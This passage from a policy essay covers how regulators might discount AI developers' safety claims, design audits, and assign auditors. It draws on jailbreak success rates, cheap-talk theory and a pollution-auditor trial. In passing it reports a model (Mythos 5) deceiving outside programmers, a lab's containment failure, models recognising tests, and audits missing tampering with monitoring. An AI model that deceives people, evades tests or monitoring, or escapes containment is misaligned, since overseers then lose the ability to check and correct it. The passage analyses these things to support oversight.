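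The next adjustment is for the choice of attacks, because the developer's testers used only published techniques. Outside testers tried new ones and succeeded 20% of the time. If the regulator expects a fifth of serious attempts to use new techniques, the failure rate is 6.4% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20%).

Finally, nobody tested long conversations, which the regulator expects to make up a tenth of serious attempts. The rate stays at 6.4% if the safeguard works as well in those conversations as elsewhere, and rises to 15.8% if it never works in them.

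| Adjustment | Attempts that get through | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (the developer's claim) | 1% | 99% |
| Corrected count | 3% | 97% |
| New techniques included | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| Long conversations allowed for | 6.4% to 15.8% | 84.2% to 93.6% |

The developer did not lie in this example, but at least six times as many attempts get through as it claimed. The regulator should publish its own assumptions, such as the share of attackers who will use new techniques, so that the developer can challenge them with evidence.

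A regulator can make a decision from a range if all of it falls on one side of the regulator's limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. The safeguard would exceed it if more than about 42% of attempts in long conversations succeeded. The Treasury calls a break-even figure like this a switching value. From it, the regulator can see which test to ask for next, and that a rough answer will do unless the result is near 42%.

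The adjusted figure is still a success rate per attempt, and attackers can try again. Even at the regulator's limit of 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

### Claims of ability, safety and danger

A regulator should mark down claims of safety, including claims that a model can't do something dangerous. It should not mark down a claim like Anthropic's about the hacking ability of Mythos 5, although a buyer should.

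A regulator can make two mistakes, allowing the release of a dangerous model or delaying a safe one, and they do different amounts of harm. If the first would do nine times as much harm as the second, the regulator should delay the release whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. At exactly 10%, both choices have the same expected harm, because allowing the release carries a 10% chance of nine units of harm and delaying it carries a 90% chance of one unit.

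Developers also have less reason to invent a danger than to invent a safeguard, since admitting danger can cost them sales. Sacks and other critics still suspect some developers of exaggerating danger, and the same calculation can allow for this. Suppose 5% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and a developer would report the danger in 80% of those cases.

| Developer's habit | False reports of danger | Chance of danger after a report |
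|---|---|---|
| Reports danger reluctantly | 4% of safe models | 51% |
| Exaggerates danger for publicity | 20% of safe models | 17% |

These numbers are invented too. Even if the critics are right about the developer, the chance of danger is above the 10% limit, so the regulator should hold the release until someone has tested the model. The chance would stay at 5% only if the developer raised the alarm as often about safe models as about dangerous ones. The argument also depends on how much harm a delay would do. A regulator who could respond only with a long ban would need stronger evidence than one who could order a week of tests.

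A government that both buys and regulates AI needs two adjusted figures for the same claim. If its purchasing office marks down a model's claimed hacking ability and passes only the lower figure to the safety regulator, the regulator will underestimate the threat.

### Too few past cases

The strongest practical objection is that AI has no set of cases comparable to the 355 railways. The outside checks of AI capability described earlier yielded only 13 pairs of figures, and hardly anyone has counted how often claims about safeguards fail. With so little evidence, a regulator who announced a standard 30% discount would be guessing.

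Some scholars also doubt the method's premise that biased forecasters cause overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Peter Love and others mainly blame complexity and uncertainty. If they are right, an average of past errors still helps when new projects are about as difficult as past ones. It helps less in AI, where a new model may differ from the last in ways that change how safeguards fail.

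Early adjustments should be small, with a wide range around them. A regulator can make a small adjustment without trusting the claim, because it can withhold approval until the range narrows. Flyvbjerg describes the statistical principle as moving a forecaster's best guess towards the average of the reference class and widening the range towards the spread of past results.

As evidence builds up, the regulator can give more weight to each developer's own record. Suppose outsiders have overturned 30% of all safeguard claims, and the regulator treats that average as if it were worth ten claims by the developer. It adds three failures and ten claims to the developer's record and recalculates the rate:

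- a new developer starts at 30%
- one with no failures in five claims has a rate of 3 in 15, or 20%
- one with two failures in 40 claims has a rate of 5 in 50, or 10%
- one with six failures in ten claims has a rate of 9 in 20, or 45%

The value of ten is a judgment. A regulator that has little confidence in the overall average should choose a lower number, so that the developer's own results soon count for more. It can also give less weight to claims about safeguards that the developer has since replaced.

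All of this depends on keeping records. The Department for Transport's *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation* encourages organizations to record both forecasts and final costs at each project milestone. For AI, the record would need to include the exact wording of the claim, the model version, the test conditions and what outsiders later found. Homes England, the UK government's housing agency, lets a project replace the general adjustments with its own reference class once someone can demonstrate that the forecasts are accurate. An AI regulator could start with rough general adjustments and replace them in the same way.

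### Developers who expect the discount

AI developers could respond to a known discount as contractors can, by inflating their claims to cancel it out. Suppose a safeguard deserves a score of 50 out of 100, but its developer wants the regulator to believe it deserves 60. If the regulator takes 10 points off every claim, the developer claims 70. If the regulator learns to take off 20, the developer claims 80, and this can continue until every developer claims 100.

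Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can reveal. In a simple version of their model, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and both sides know that the developer wants the regulator to think its score is 10 points higher than it is. The regulator can't rely on an exact score, but it can believe a developer that says only whether its score is above or below 30.

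This works because the regulator assumes a score of 15, the middle of the range, when a developer says "below 30", and 65 when it says "above 30". A developer with a true score of 30 would like the regulator to believe 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. A developer with a lower score prefers 15, because 65 is too far above what it wants the regulator to believe, and one with a higher score prefers 65. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the regulator could learn nothing from their claims.

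The model assumes that a developer wants the regulator to overestimate its safety only up to a point. If a company always wants the highest possible rating, the regulator should ignore any of its scores that can't be checked. From other companies, a rough category may be more believable than an exact percentage.

Disclosure theory deals with evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot fake, because the regulator can check it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that withholding such evidence can itself reveal information. Suppose four developers have test scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If none of them published, the regulator would assume the average, 60, for each. The two that scored above 60 would therefore publish. The regulator would then assume 40 for the remaining two, so the developer with 50 would publish as well, and everyone would know that the last one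 had scored 30.

That reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know which developers have run the test, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half of all developers have not run it, and that their systems are just as good on average. The regulator's best guess for a silent developer's score is then about 53. Developers that scored 50 or 30 do better by staying silent, because the regulator can't distinguish them from those with no results. A company that suspects its safeguard is weak may also avoid testing it. The regulator can prevent both by requiring every developer to run the test and report the result.

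### Honest developers

A uniform discount is also unfair to developers that report accurately. Suppose two companies each claim that a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks. One is right, and the other's safeguard blocks only 85%. If the regulator takes five points off both claims, it underrates the honest company's safeguard by five points and overrates the other's by five, which gives the honest company a reason to exaggerate next time.

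Discounts can also keep good products from the public. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference-class forecasting would have stopped some projects that lost money, but it would also have rejected some that were worth building, and it would not have improved the economic results overall.

The regulator can reduce both problems by exempting claims from the discount once an independent tester has confirmed them. Similarly, the Treasury's rule has officials lower the adjustment once someone has verified the evidence. The accurate company in the example would gain from paying for a test, while the other would probably avoid one. The regulator could then lower its estimate for companies that decline a test, provided the test is cheap. Otherwise, it could penalize small companies that decline only because they can't afford one.

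The exemption should cover only what the tester checked. If a tester confirms that a filter blocks 95% of published attacks in English, the regulator still has to adjust for new attacks and other languages. If the developer changes the filter, the exemption should lapse until somebody repeats the test.

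## Which checks fit AI developers, and who should run them

Exempting confirmed claims from the discount makes sense only if whoever confirmed them was competent and had no reason to please the developer. Few current rules guarantee that. Most require developers to publish their own reports and forbid them to lie.

### What the rules require now

Three US states have passed laws for frontier developers, and most of their requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

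| Rule | What developers report themselves | What an outsider verifies | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, release reports, risks from internal use, serious incidents within 15 days | Nothing | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework, release reports, serious incidents within 72 hours | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
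| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Compliance with the law, once a year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, serious incidents | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | Whatever the company tells the government's testers | Government testers can examine a model before release | None published, though knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime |

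Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California requires large developers to report how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Skadden's *Illinois AI Safety Law* analysis (2026) says that the auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. Much of the law tells developers to follow safety frameworks that they wrote themselves, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor will see unredacted documents. But the developer only has to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

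All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk but make exceptions for good faith. Like the rules on certified cost data, these bans cover misreported facts but not sincere over-optimism. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue risks $1 million for a first false statement in any of the three states, but up to $600 million for misleading answers to a formal request from the European Commission.

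The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what the testers look for or what happens if a model does badly.

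In September, President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It too is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the commission had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

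An inquiry is not a finding that either company lied, but the commission can subpoena the internal records needed to tell a mistake from a lie. No state law yet requires an outsider to read those records. However, the commission usually acts after the event, and a company's first deception case tends to end in an order to stop, as Workado's did, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

### Six defense checks and their AI counterparts

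Amodei's November plan comes closest to a milestone review. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and that the government could block training, internal use or release. An AI regulator would need the legal power to do this because, unlike the Pentagon, it has no funding to withhold.

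The timing of defense reviews suits AI development poorly. A 30-day review adds less than 1% to a 12-year weapons program but takes up a sixth of a six-month product cycle. A review at release also comes too late for a model that the company's own staff have been using for months. OpenAI's containment failure in September involved a research model, so a check on finished products would have missed it. Reviews therefore need to come before internal use. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future ones. An outside reviewer could use that gap, although the company chose its length.

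The AI equivalent of an independent cost estimate is an outsider's own judgment of how dangerous a model is, which goes further than rerunning the developer's tests. Under a proposal in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), an evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish criticism freely.

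OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what government evaluators found and how the developers responded. This resembles making officials explain in writing why they rejected a higher cost estimate, a practice the Pentagon's experience suggests is worthwhile. Pentagon analysts can look up what a similar radar cost, but AI evaluators would still have no record of how often a "low" risk rating proved wrong.

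CAISI and UK AISI already do some of the independent testing for AI that DOT&E does for weapons. The EU code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Outside evaluators need to control the test conditions for the same reason they do in defense. They also need copies of the model with its safeguards switched off, and they need to account for the possibility that the model recognizes the test.

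A government can also weaken its own testing office. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent. That would help, but DOT&E was also established by law and still lost about three-quarters of its authorized posts.

Test results can go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues would match each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review management practices periodically and again after a major release or serious incident, and would use automated monitoring for behavior that can change from day to day. This approach fits AI better than a single test before full production.

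Incident reporting for AI partly resembles the defense law that makes the Pentagon report large overruns. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants incident reports because testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". When an overrun counts as a critical breach, the defense law also forces the Pentagon to justify the program again or end it. California and New York don't require a developer to justify its model again after it reports an incident.

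The definition of an incident is also narrow. In Anthropic's framework, which closely follows California's wording, deception counts only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack in July might not have qualified, because it deceived outside programmers and AISI found no real-world harm. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October set an even higher bar for blocking a model, which would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

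Those thresholds may suit a ban, but they are far too high for an early warning. The Pentagon has to notify Congress when a weapon's unit cost is 15% over its current baseline. An AI regulator could make a company justify its safeguard again if outsiders got past it at twice the rate the company had reported. The company would have to put that rate on record before release, which would provide the baseline that AI now lacks.

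Certified data may be the easiest check to copy. Anthropic's framework would make developers certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. A regulator would learn more from certificates about specific facts, such as the model version, the number of attempts and every test the company ran. A developer that had to certify every run could not present the best of five as the only one. Illinois already makes developers keep unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so an investigator could compare them with the published versions. A regulator could not copy the Pentagon's refund for overpayments, because it doesn't pay the developer.

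None of the three state laws offers whistleblowers a share of the fine. The California and Illinois laws protect employees from retaliation, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Californians can sue over it. Under the False Claims Act, an insider can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The same percentage of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which might not tempt an engineer who owns company stock worth more than that and could lose a career in the industry. Rewards would be a stronger incentive if fines grew with a company's worldwide revenue, as Anthropic proposes.

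The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of large penalties. This program could cover reports about an AI company that lied to investors about a safeguard, but not about one that lied only to a safety regulator.

### How much an audit can rule out

An audit can consist of three weeks of questioning a model or years of access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels by how much confidence each audit justifies.

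| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model's answers and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, with some view of the model's workings, plus logs and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
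| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

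The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most at present. A level 1 auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of what it did. A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares its written policies with what staff describe, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. That last check would have caught the substitutions behind the headline scores of o3 and Llama 4. A level 2 auditor would also have a fair chance of spotting a safety case as careless as the Nimrod's.

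Neither level 1 nor level 2 gives much protection against a company that tries to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. In the meantime, a regulator who suspects fraud will have to rely on subpoenas and whistleblowers.

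The Illinois audit doesn't match any of these levels. The auditor gets the internal documents that a level 2 audit needs, but the law mainly requires a finding on compliance, which does not necessarily involve testing a model. A company could therefore pass the audit without anyone trying to break its safeguards.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst about whatever the developer withheld, which removes much of the benefit of refusing. Financial auditors have a similar practice.

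### Who picks, pays and licenses the auditor

The main company proposals agree that outsiders should check developers' claims but differ on who controls the outsiders.

| Proposal | Who picks the auditor or evaluator | Who pays | Who licenses or certifies | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The developer, for its yearly audit | Not specified | CAISI certifies technical assessors | No |
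| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer at first; perhaps random assignment in high-stakes cases | Perhaps the government or an industry pool | Perhaps a government licensing system | Possibly, for listed violations |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Government agencies, unless they do the testing themselves | Yes, including internal training and use |

Amodei's plan gives the government the most power but leaves open the two choices most likely to affect an auditor's independence. It would also put evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. They could notice a problem months before an annual auditor would, but working beside a company's staff every day may also lead them to share the staff's assumptions.

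In Congress, the bipartisan draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year to continue setting standards and to build and oversee a program of independent verification organizations, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A California bill that passed the state Senate 31 to 7 would create a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

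All these plans assume that capable auditors will exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties OpenAI lists have to be introduced in order, because the most important ones depend on measurement methods and assessors that aren't available yet. If Congress required audits before then, companies would buy whatever audits were available. OpenAI does want CAISI to build expertise before it takes on mandatory evaluations.

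The best evidence on who should pick and pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one:

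- the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other inspectors repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards (back-checks)
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

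Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives affected their reporting more than skill or character did. The trial can't show which change mattered most, or whether random assignment would be enough without back-checks, because the plants got all the changes together.

The Illinois audit looks more like Gujarat's old system because the developer hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that payment cannot depend on the result. That rule prevents bonuses for clean reports, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues wouldn't require funding from outside the audited company until level 3. The Gujarat results suggest that payment by the audited company can corrupt even simple measurements, so there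 is a good case for requiring outside funding earlier.

Back-checks could make leniency unprofitable. Suppose a generous report would earn an auditor $200,000 in repeat business. If inspectors recheck one report in five, always catch a false one, and can revoke a license worth $2 million, a false report costs the auditor $400,000 on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator doesn't have to repeat every audit.

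Developers' claims about AI would be harder to back-check than smoke readings because some are judgments. An inspector can repeat a test of an AI system's filter if the company has kept the same version, but cannot remeasure the judgment that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Two teams could instead assess the same safety case without seeing each other's conclusions, and a regulator could investigate where they disagreed.

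Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors. Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators, partly on how rigorous their public reasoning is, and randomly assign the highly rated ones in high-stakes cases. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, with power to revoke accreditation. With only a few qualified firms, losing one would greatly reduce auditing capacity, so the overseer might hesitate to revoke a firm's accreditation.

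### Objections to mandatory checks

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit would cost about $1 million, or around 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. They stress that their figures are very uncertain, and the figures may not include the company's own staff time. Sacks's worry about businesses with many small models is a reason to audit a company's practices once instead of auditing each model, and to exempt businesses below the threshold. Illinois could largely settle how much audits cost companies of different sizes by collecting their audit bills and staff hours from 2028.

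To limit delays, OpenAI proposes giving CAISI a legal deadline for testing a model and letting the developer release it without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a government could let every model be released by keeping CAISI short of staff. A better compromise might allow ordinary models to be released at the deadline but hold any model that the developer had rated in its highest danger category. Testers could also start while the developer is using the model internally, so that less of the work falls in the last month.

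Disputes over delay in defense programs became clearer once somebody separated the time spent testing from the time spent fixing what the tests found. CAISI could publish the same two figures for each AI model. If most of the delay came from waiting for testers, the companies' complaint about delay would be justified, and the agency would need more people or shorter tests.

Auditors with deep access could leak a model or the details of its defenses, and an auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them. Companies negotiating mergers already handle similar risks by letting a small team read sensitive files in a closed environment and keeping that team away from business decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side protects its secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't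 in commercial use.

The risk of giving evaluators deep access is worth taking only if it helps them find more faults. To test this, researchers could plant known faults in several models, give teams different amounts of access, and count how many faults each team finds. If teams with full access do no better than teams that can only ask the model questions, a regulator should settle for less access. Deeper access has helped a good deal in exercises of this kind, but researchers have run too few to say how much access is enough.

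Auditors may side with the industry without being bribed, because they trained there or hope to work there. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that enforcement is hollow if the only experts able to audit AI work for the companies being regulated. Waiting periods between jobs help, but they shrink an already small pool of auditors, so governments would also have to pay enough to train and keep their own experts. Back-checks would show whether auditors who later joined a developer had been more lenient towards it.

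Regulators could test auditor payment rules by randomizing individual claims, since there are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies, as Gujarat's trial did. For example, out of 200 claims about safeguards, half could go to auditors the developer picks and pays, and half to auditors chosen at random and paid from a pool. A government team would then retest a random sample from each half. If false passes were equally common in both, developers would have a strong argument for choosing their own auditors.

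Capture can also happen while the rules are being written. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei offered a plan for regulating it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but a company can sincerely hold that view and still prefer rules that suit it. Congress can limit the problem by judging each provision separately. For example, randomly assigning auditors would prevent Anthropic, as well as its rivals, from choosing its own.

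A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. This is a practical concern, since the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. OpenAI's plan avoids the danger by giving CAISI no power to block models, but a developer could then release one that had failed every test. Anthropic's framework suggests requiring the agency to go to court, allowing it to act only on listed violations, and giving companies a fast appeal. In an emergency, the agency could act first, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it.

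Those limits would also slow down an honest regulator, and they only work if outsiders can see the decisions. An agency should publish each decision with the test results behind it, leaving out details that would help attackers. Researchers could then check whether models with similar results received similar treatment regardless of who made them. Outsiders cannot compare decisions made under the current voluntary framework, so neither the administration nor its critics can show whether it has been fair.
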